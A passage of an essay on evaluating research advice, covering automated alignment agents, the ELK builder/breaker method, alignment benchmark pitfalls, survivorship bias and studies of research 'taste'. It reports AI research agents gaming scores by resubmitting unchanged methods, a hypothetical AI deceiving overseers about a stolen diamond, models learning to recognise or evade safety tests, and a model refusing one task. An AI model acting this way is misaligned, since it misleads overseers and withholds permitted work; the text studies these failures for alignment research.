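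For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and did better than the untrained models in almost all the automated conversations designed to provoke the failures. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the result did not generalize.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers addressed, after an average of 6.4 hours. But only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results. Their score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring one would look about 5.3 points better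 than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. The unseen benchmark and the conversations are better evidence that the methods work.

In a separate comparison, 30 runs that each started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests human judgment about methods added little here. But people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, and the study didn't test whether agents could do that.

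In the experiment closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for this same audit, so the 65% should be checked with another test before anyone relies on it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why these results may not extend to research without a good metric. Even agents that aren't trying to sabotage anything could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Developers would then be confident that a new system was safe when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to work that is hard to supervise.

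### Looking for a counterexample

Christiano's way of working needs no metric. He proposes a training method, then tries to describe a plausible way it could produce a dangerously misaligned system. If he can, he changes the method or drops it, without building anything. In the 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu present this as a game between a builder, who proposes methods, and a breaker, who looks for counterexamples.

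Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the cameras will show. The AI may know that a thief has replaced the diamond with a copy, even though the picture looks normal. The builder suggests training it to answer questions about the diamond, using cases where people know the answer. The breaker replies that the AI might learn to give the answer a person would give after watching the cameras. Those answers would be correct in every training case but wrong when a thief fooled the cameras. More training examples of the same kind wouldn't help, so the builder needs a different idea.

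This is like using a counterexample to rule out a proof. Researchers can use it to reject a whole class of methods in an afternoon, and can apply it to future systems that nobody can test yet. But a mathematician can check a counterexample exactly, while people may disagree about whether a story about a future AI is plausible. Researchers may also reject something that would work well in practice, and a breaker who finds no counterexample may just lack imagination. Carlsmith's doubts about evaluating conceptual research therefore apply here too.

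### The five rules in alignment research

Evaluation awareness aside, the advice to read the raw data still holds, and it matters even more when the metric is doubtful. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A sample question helps explain why. It mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

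Simple baselines are just as useful in alignment research, which also needs some extra ones. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models whether an AI agent's actions were unsafe. The actions were unsafe in 52.7% of cases and the benchmark uses the F1 score, so a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. The equivalent baseline for a refusal benchmark is a model that refuses everything. Another useful baseline is a more capable model without the new safety technique, since capability alone may raise the score.

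Researchers can't estimate a system's performance ceiling by giving one part of it the right answer if nobody knows the right answer. They can instead use model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted faults. Their makers know which faults they planted, so they can calculate what share of them a method finds.

Testing the riskiest assumption first still makes sense, but in alignment this is often the assumption that the benchmark measures the right thing, which more training runs won't test. Steinhardt's rule for ordering tasks also assumes that a researcher will find out whether a task has failed, which may not be true here. Researchers could instead look for a counterexample before building anything, or score several existing models on a new benchmark and compare the resulting ranking with those from established benchmarks. Desai and colleagues have published their models'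 scores, so this comparison could take fairly little work.

Fast iteration is the habit most likely to mislead alignment researchers. It is fine for exploration. Perez, for example, once woke up with an idea for a question that might show whether models understand their own situation, tried it on some models and soon had a concrete way to study the topic. Iteration becomes dangerous when researchers keep changing a model until the problems disappear, because this also selects for problems that the tests miss.

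Keeping a check out of training helps only if developers don't use it too often. Suppose every version of a model has a serious fault, and the check misses it 10% of the time. If the developers make small changes and try again after each failure, and the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 versions will pass. Developers should therefore investigate the cause of each failure and use a new check on any version that passes after many attempts. Repeated tries were also the main form of cheating by the automated researchers. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of these involved resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

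The advice to distrust surprising results still holds, but researchers also need to distrust reassuring ones. If a safety method lowers the measured rate of deception to zero, the model may have become honest, learned to recognize the test, or learned to deceive in a way the scoring misses. The researcher should decide beforehand which further tests could distinguish these explanations.

Small samples are another reason for caution, since safety studies often compare only a handful of models. With seven models, Wang, Han and colleagues seemed to find a trade-off between recognizing harmless actions and refusing to carry out harmful tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

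## Does success show that the advice works?

Most research advice comes from researchers who did well. Those who followed the same rules and did not succeed rarely write guides, so readers see an unrepresentative sample. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons only from successes because we don't see the failures.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 500 are careful and 500 are bold. The outcomes of the careful ones' careers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For the bold ones, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 2. Boldness therefore makes the average outcome worse, but it also makes extreme outcomes more common:

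| Outcome | Careful researchers | Bold researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Above 2 | 11 | 53 |
| Above 0 | 250 | 201 |
| Below −2 | 11 | 113 |
| Below −3 | 1 | 53 |

To score above 3, a careful researcher has to be three standard deviations above the average for careful researchers. A bold one has to be only (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75 standard deviations above the average for bold researchers. Someone who interviewed the 21 stars would hear from 20 bold researchers, but not from the 53 bold researchers who scored below −3, and might recommend boldness to everyone.

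The bias appears even if the bar is much lower. If everyone who scores below 0 leaves the field, the bold researchers who remain average 1.43 and the careful ones 0.80. Someone who surveyed only the remaining researchers would conclude that boldness raises scores.

Jerker Denrell made this argument about companies in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). He showed that a risky practice with no effect on average performance can still look beneficial in a sample of survivors. According to Krakovsky (2004), he got the idea in a seminar about people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support from sceptics. Denrell thought someone would need the same qualities "to fail spectacularly", since a bad project loses the most money when its founder persists and keeps persuading others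 to fund it.

Schulman's advice against switching problems too often is open to the same objection. A researcher who spent five years on an idea that failed probably isn't writing a guide. Schulman does consider failures, and says that some exceptionally smart and hard-working people fail to do great research mainly because they work on unimportant problems. But it is easier to call a problem unimportant once the work on it has failed. Denrell describes a similar habit in business, where people call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it didn't.

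Being bold could still be the right choice for some of the 1,000 researchers. It raises the chance of scoring above 3 from 0.13% to 4%, so it makes sense for someone who shares Hamming's ambitions and cares only about reaching that level. A doctoral student who needs a job in three years may care more about avoiding a score below −2, which happens to 23% of the bold researchers and 2% of the careful ones.

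### Skill and luck

Successful researchers may also have been luckier than others. *A normative theory of luck* summarizes several models of how this can happen. In one, competition has already removed everyone without great skill, so the remaining differences are mostly luck. In another, early luck leads to further success, as when a paper gets cited because it already has many citations. In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) argue that in that case the very best results can come from people less able than those ranked just below them.

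*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) uses a formal model to show that having predicted a big hit may be a sign of poor forecasting. Suppose ten of 1,000 new ideas become big hits. One researcher predicts success for 200 of them and is right about six. Another predicts success for five and is right about three. The first made twice as many correct predictions, but only 3% of her predictions came true, compared with 60% for the second.

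Other evidence is more favourable to famous researchers. *Decision making and problem solving in organizations* describes a study in which Liu and Tsay compared the citations of academic publications with their merit as judged in a survey of academics. The mismatch was greatest for publications with moderately high success. The most successful ones seemed to need both high quality and early recognition. If the same is true of researchers, the most famous ones are probably very good, but that doesn't show which of their habits made them so.

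### Do the best performers give the best advice?

Highly skilled people can still give poor advice. In a series of studies with 8,693 adults, *Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) tested whether better performers give better advice. In one study, 100 people played six 60-second rounds of Word Scramble, a game of finding as many words as possible in a grid of letters, and then wrote advice for future players.

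The researchers randomly divided another 2,085 people into two groups. One group played a round, read advice from a randomly chosen adviser and played five more rounds, while the other played six rounds without advice. The random pairing matters because keener players might otherwise have chosen better advisers, and the effect of their effort would have been mistaken for an effect of the advice.

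Players did better after reading advice, but the best performers' advice helped no more than anyone else's. A study with darts gave similar results. Yet the best performers believed their advice was the best, and its readers also rated it more highly, though nobody had told them how well their advisers had played.

To find out why, the researchers had two assistants assess the advice on seven properties, including how articulate, authoritative and actionable it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people thought the advice was, and that number was unrelated to how much the advice actually helped.

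The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* gives the researchers' possible explanations for why experts' advice isn't always better. Experts may leave out basic points because they no longer have to think about them. For example, a natural baseball player might forget to tell a beginner how to grip the bat. Experts may also be poor at explaining what they know, or suggest more than anyone can put into practice.

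All three could apply to machine learning. Someone who has trained hundreds of networks may inspect the data without thinking of it as a step. The guides also contain so many suggestions that a reader could easily be impressed but change nothing. Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* covers keyboard shortcuts and when to plot results on logarithmic axes, as well as how to order experiments.

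But Word Scramble and darts differ from research in ways that could change the result. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, points out that the studies tested advice on how to do something. An expert's advice on what to do may be more useful, just as a billionaire investor's stock tips could be worth following even if the investor can't teach investing. Much research advice is about what to do, such as which problem to work on. Young also notes that players had little time to absorb long advice, whereas a researcher can return to a guide for years.

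The advisers also differed from Schulman and Perez, since they had played six short rounds and had probably never taught anyone the game. Schulman bases his guide on advising other researchers as well as on his own work, and Perez wrote his for people he supervises. Both have watched others try their suggestions and sometimes fail, which should make their advice better than advice based only on their own work. Even so, supervisors choose whom to work with, and they can't see how the same people would have done without the advice.

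### What the guides offer as evidence

Steinhardt gives unusually specific evidence for his method in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. He made little progress for over a year before he adopted it, then completed a project every four months on average. He says other changes also contributed, but expects the ideas to at least double the productivity of anyone who doesn't already work in a similar way.

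Experience alone could explain some of the improvement, and so could luck, because people tend to try a new method when things are going badly. Suppose a researcher completes projects at random times, at a constant average rate of three a year. The chance of completing none in a given year is e^(−3), or about 5%, so about ten of 200 such researchers would complete none that year. If those ten then adopted a useless method, they would still average three projects each the next year, and some might write about the method and credit it for the improvement. A before-and-after comparison of one person can't rule out luck, though this doesn't show that Steinhardt was merely lucky.

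Schulman observes that the biggest bursts of important work come from a small number of groups, and he attributes this to their concentration of expertise, not to their members being dramatically smarter. This is part of his case for joining a strong group and asking experienced people what to work on. But those groups can choose among the best applicants and often have more computing power, so they would produce more important work even if their members learned nothing from each other.

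Nanda more modestly describes his process as one that "has worked for me and others", and says it isn't the definitive way to do research.

The authors' agreement may not make up for the weakness of each personal account, because they have read one another's work. Schulman recommends Hamming's talk and Michael Nielsen's *Principles of Effective Research*, and says his own guide covers similar material. Wei defers to Hamming, Schulman and Karpathy, and Perez says most of the ideas in his document centre on Steinhardt's principle of reducing uncertainty as fast as possible. Miranda's short guide (2026) defines velocity as the rate at which a researcher reduces uncertainty, and takes the related term "vectoring" from Bernstein's Stanford course.

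Suppose a reader thinks a rule has a 50% chance of being good, and that an author is twice as likely to recommend a good rule as a bad one. Five independent recommendations would multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32 and raise the chance to 97%. If four of the five authors only repeated the first, the odds would just double, and the chance would be 67%.

The agreement among these authors is probably partial evidence that the advice works, because the later authors did more than copy. Perez used Steinhardt's principle in his own projects and presumably would have dropped it if it had been useless. Bernstein's Stanford slides trace the idea of velocity to rapid prototyping in design, so designers and machine learning researchers may have arrived at fast iteration independently.

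### Rules that don't depend on success stories

Some of the advice would be just as convincing if the researchers giving it had failed. Anyone can check the proof of Steinhardt's rule for ordering a project's steps. Jiang and colleagues' finding that ordinary monitoring missed most silent bugs is a good reason to run specific checks, whoever recommends them.

The proof supports the ordering rule but doesn't show how much time a researcher would save by following it. Someone who was already working in the right order would save none, so the proof doesn't support Steinhardt's claim that the rule will double anyone's productivity.

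No proof or bug report can show whether to start from a goal, how long to persist with a struggling project or how much to read. The evidence for rules on these questions comes mainly from researchers' careers, where survivorship bias distorts it most.

### A study that checked for survivors

Researchers can sometimes measure how much of an apparent benefit is due to selection. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, asked whether an early failure makes scientists better. Successful people often say that failing early helped them, but looking only at successful people leaves out those who gave up after failing.

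"Early-career setback and future career impact" studied junior scientists who applied for R01 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years, and funding depends largely on reviewers' scores. The paper compared 561 applicants who scored just above the funding threshold with 623 who scored just below it. The groups had been similar on all 11 characteristics measured, including earlier publications and citations, so the main difference was that most applicants above the threshold got the money.

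Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the near-miss group and the narrow winners published about the same number of papers over the next ten years. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were in the top 5% for citations in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers.

But a near miss also raised the chance of leaving the NIH system permanently by about 12.6 percentage points. If the weakest scientists left, the rest would look better on average even if they had learned nothing from failing.

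To test this, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners until the same share of each group remained. They chose those who had later published the most papers with the fewest hits, which gave the remaining winners the highest hit rate they could plausibly have had. The gap shrank, but a paper from the near-miss group still had 17% higher odds of being a hit. Selection therefore seems to explain only part of the advantage.

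This doesn't mean that failure is good for a career. Suppose each scientist who stays writes ten papers. If all 100 narrow winners stayed, they would produce 133 hits, while 100 near-miss applicants would produce about 142 if 12 of them left. Counting those who left would reduce the near-miss group's advantage from 21% to about 7%, without allowing for what they lost by leaving.

The evidence for the effect is also less certain than the comparison of papers suggests. That comparison gives a p-value below 0.001, but papers by the same scientist aren't independent. An analysis of individual scientists around the threshold gives a p-value of 0.041. Wang and colleagues also don't know why the near-miss group improved, because changes of topic, collaborators and institution didn't explain the gap. The study covers biomedical scientists who only just missed a grant, so it may not apply to people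 whose proposals fell far short.

The same design could test Schulman's claim about strong groups. If a leading lab ranked its applicants, researchers could compare those it barely accepted with those it barely rejected, including those who later left research.

### What a direct test would look like

The most convincing test would randomly assign researchers to different advice, as Levari and colleagues did with Word Scramble players. A training programme could give half of its new researchers Steinhardt's method and the other half equally long advice on something else, such as how to organize their notes. The lengths should match because people seem to mistake the quantity of advice for its quality. For the same reason, the test shouldn't rely on participants to say whether the advice helped. Judges who don't know which advice each person received could assess the finished projects instead.

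A large effect would be easy to detect. Suppose people complete projects at random, at an average of *a* a year in one group and *b* in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85(*a* + *b*)/(*b* − *a*)²

people for a year. If the method doubled output from 1.5 projects to 3, the test would need about 16 people per group. If it raised output by only 10%, the test would need about 1,100. Real researchers also differ in ability and in the difficulty of their projects, so the true numbers would be larger. Still, a programme with a few dozen researchers a year could test a claim of doubled productivity within a few years.

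Some rules would be quicker to test. Researchers could plant silent bugs in training code, give half the participants a list of checks and see which group finds more bugs in an afternoon. Advice on choosing problems is much harder to test, because it may take years to learn whether a problem was worth working on. Participants could also find the other group's advice online or hear it from colleagues, which would make useful advice look less effective than it is.

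Schulman and Steinhardt cite no randomized test of their advice. Some indirect evidence comes from *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs choose between known and new directions. It used simulations to estimate that the labs' output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had not explored new ideas. But this estimate depends on the study's model of how the labs made decisions, since nobody randomly assigned labs to stop exploring.

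## How well do researchers predict which experiments will work?

Even without a randomized trial of the advice, researchers can test the judgment it is meant to teach by asking people to predict results and then checking the predictions.

Psychologists have long argued about when to trust an expert's intuition. Daniel Kahneman studied its biases, while Gary Klein studied how experienced people make good decisions at work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agree that the environment must be predictable enough and the person must have had the opportunity to learn its regularities. *Naturalistic Decision-making or Algorithmic Practice* (2009), a summary of the article, adds that this learning requires rapid feedback. A person's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. According to *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler), researchers have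 broadly agreed since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under certain conditions.

Machine learning research meets these conditions unevenly. Suppose a researcher predicts which of two methods will do better and is right 60% of the time. A test at the 5% significance level needs about 190 predictions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from guessing. That would take about nine months at one prediction per working day, but more than 60 years for someone who predicts whether whole projects will succeed and finishes three a year. Researchers also get feedback only on the ideas they try, so a person who keeps rejecting good ideas may never find out.

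### Forty-five pairs of ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested researchers' predictions. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting round a model's refusals, and described them without the results. Researchers had to say which idea had performed better on more benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, because differences in set-up can make results from separate papers hard to compare.

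Twenty-five experts in natural language processing took part, five for each of five topics, including reasoning and alignment. About two-thirds had published on their topic. The experts judged 45 pairs in all and spent an average of nine minutes on each. The competing system combined a version of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a program that searched for relevant papers.

| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy | Rough 95% interval |
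|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 34% to 64% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% | – |
| Fine-tuned model | 29 | 64.4% | 50% to 79% |

Each interval extends two standard errors on either side of the accuracy. For the majority vote, the standard error is √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45), or about 7.5 percentage points. The experts may therefore be somewhat better than guessing, but the study provides no evidence that they are.

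The 60.0% isn't evidence of skill either, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic using the same 45 pairs. If five people each tossed a coin for nine pairs, the best of them would get 6.2 right on average, or 69%. The experts' predictions weren't independent, so the best of five experts without skill would be expected to score below 69%, but still above 50%.

The experts agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, which is only about six percentage points above chance. Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people voting by coin toss would agree with it 69% of the time.

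The model beat the majority vote by seven pairs. If the two sets of predictions were independent, that lead would be about 1.5 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The evidence that the model has some skill is much stronger, since it was right on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Its lower score on the experts' 45 pairs suggests that those were harder than average, so the experts might have done better on the full set.

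The model's success suggests that descriptions of ideas contain clues about results, so the environment is at least partly predictable. The experts may have had too little feedback to learn these clues, since few researchers see the answers to 6,000 such questions. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored only 51.9%. This somewhat understates its ability, because an answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea with the two ideas presented in either order. Random guessing would have scored 25%.

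*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) is a follow-up that used pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and found a similar result with a much smaller model. After fine-tuning, the model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

### What misled the experts, and what the pairs leave out

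Wen and colleagues report that mathematical complexity often misled the experts. They based this on pairs in which the more mathematical idea had lost, where a preference for mathematics could only hurt. The same preference might have helped on pairs where the more mathematical idea won. They tested the model on both kinds of pair, and it was right 79.7% of the time when the more mathematical idea won and 73.8% when it lost, so it may also be slightly biased toward mathematical ideas.

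The pairs also differ from the choices researchers face. They came from published papers, which usually present a new method that beat its competitors, whereas a researcher choosing a project has to recognize ideas that will fail. Some of the winners may have won only because their inventors tuned them more carefully. Researchers also don't have to choose a project in nine minutes from a written summary, and they can ask a colleague or run a pilot first.

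Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the model on 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with a baseline. It was right on 21 of them (63.6%), with a rough 95% confidence interval of 47% to 80%. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the baseline won. If the baseline won 21 times, always choosing it would have been just as accurate.

Even a real ability of this size would save only a little time. Suppose one of two ideas works, and testing each takes 30 days. Someone who picks the first one to test at random needs 45 days on average to find the one that works. Someone who picks correctly 60% of the time needs 42 days, and someone who picks correctly 77% of the time needs 37. A two-day pilot that identified the working idea 90% of the time would save more time than either level of intuition, bringing the average down to 35 days, including the pilot.

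### Ratings before and after the work

Reviewers often rate ideas before anyone has tried them, and those ratings can mislead. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) summarizes two studies by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto that illustrate this. In the first, experts who didn't know who had written each idea rated a language model's ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. In the second, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, researchers carried out ideas from the first study, and the model's advantage disappeared. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports only that the advantage narrowed.

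The unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used came from this project. Carrying one out took an average of 103 hours, so the 35 ideas in their dataset represent about 3,600 hours of work. The time required helps explain why most studies collect ratings without carrying out the ideas. The change is in the average for each group of ideas, so the experts' ratings could still contain some information about which individual ideas would work.

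Language models have trouble rating proposals too. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. Kanke describes the models tested as strongly biased towards approval.

### Judgment as saved computing time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared people and models on longer projects. It used eight new machine learning tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code for everyone, so differences in programming skill mattered less. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 processor.

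The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and they couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure judgment by how much computing time it saves:

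multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours,

where both count the processor time needed to reach the lower of the two final scores. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. They also compare final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert attempt gets 1.

| Who designed the experiments | Multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
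|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best expert attempt | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 was much faster than the best expert attempts, but its final results were only slightly better. The interval for its multiplier is wide because there were only eight tasks and a model's multiplier could vary enormously between tasks. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed its multiplier.

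The comparison is demanding for the models in one respect, because it sets their average over six attempts against the best expert on each task, out of three on average. The best of three people is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Jaffe and Sherburn mention a large variance in human performance but don't put a number on it, so the results don't show how far ahead of a typical expert Opus 5.5 would be.

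The experts usually changed one thing per experiment and were more willing to abandon one partway through. In the best attempts, they cancelled an average of 5.4 experiments, compared with 0.6 for Fable 5.1, which often put several training runs into one experiment. The early model o1 mostly kept adjusting the hyperparameters of its first working solution.

More thinking between experiments may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer before waiting for results, it often wrote down numerical predictions and what would make it stop an experiment. It also searched the literature more widely. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, and the predictions may not have caused the improvement.

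### Easy checking and unavoidable noise

Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to verify. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes and had little noise, and everyone could see a validation score that closely matched the final test. On four tasks, they also hid the metric and validation data from the models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. This suggests that the main results may not carry over to work such as alignment research, which often lacks a good metric. It doesn't show that the experts would have beaten the model without a metric, because they had done the normal version of the tasks.

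*TasteVal* also gives a rough idea of how predictable experiments are. Models had to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that attempt. Repeating the last score as the forecast gave an average error of 0.61. They reran 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, so about a third of the simple forecast's error was unpredictable noise. Recent models' errors are about halfway between 0.61 and 0.21.

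### Running every experiment on the list

Researchers normally run only the experiments they expect to be useful, which makes it hard to tell whether they chose well. Kanke avoided this problem by attempting every proposed experiment. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, and each proposed five small experiments per paper. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of several copies of itself. Before any experiment ran, the models ranked the five proposals for each paper and estimated each proposal's probability of passing a threshold they had set. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results.

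A model's first choice was the experiment that the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But it beat the experiment the model had written down first by only three percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. The models tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank the experiments in roughly the order they had written them. Much of their apparent skill in ranking may therefore come from the order in which they generated the experiments.

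Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the experiment passed and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the experiment passes and 0.49 if it fails. The models averaged 0.192, better than the 0.240 from using the other papers' average pass rate as the forecast. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five plans did about as well as the one that had designed the experiments.

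Passing the threshold is also a poor measure of an experiment's success. In one case, four proposals tested the same hypothesis, and the reviewing models rated all four results as supporting it. Three proposals required a difference of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth required eight and failed. A forecaster could look good just by setting easy thresholds.

The study had no human forecasters, and two of its three judges were also models being tested. Benchmarks of this kind often lack human forecasters. A commenter on *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* asked whether a human researcher could score highly on another such benchmark.

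### Three abilities called taste

These studies and others from 2026 use the word "taste" for at least three abilities. One is predicting results, which Wen and colleagues tested. In *TasteVal*, this ability can save computing time because a researcher can skip an experiment whose result is already clear.

Another skill is matching the preferences of a research community. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. They trained a model on pairs of papers from the same field and year, and it picked the more cited paper 82.7% of the time. They used only pairs with clearly different citation counts, so this result doesn't show that citations are easier to predict than experimental results. A paper can also attract citations because its topic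 is popular, whether or not its method works well.

Zhong and colleagues gave models the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared the models' proposals with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. A proposal that matches nothing could be a good idea that everyone missed, so the team also asked experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing their source. The unmatched proposals did worst, and the models' proposals trailed the papers most on expected success. But expected success is a prediction, and the experts in the 45-pair study got predictions of this kind right only about half the time.

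*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experts' preferences as the standard for judging AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs of proposals, it estimates that human researchers agree 77% of the time, while the model Claude Fable 5 scored 60%. The study reached this level of agreement by having researchers discuss their differences and by keeping only the judgments they felt strongly about. Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence applies here, since people can agree confidently and still be wrong about which project would succeed.

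The third ability is knowing when the evidence is sufficient. Someone can predict results well and still lack this ability, for example by accepting a lucky run because it confirms the prediction. Kanke cites *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, as evidence that agents judge this poorly. In the *TasteVal* transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, people were still better at it than models. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.
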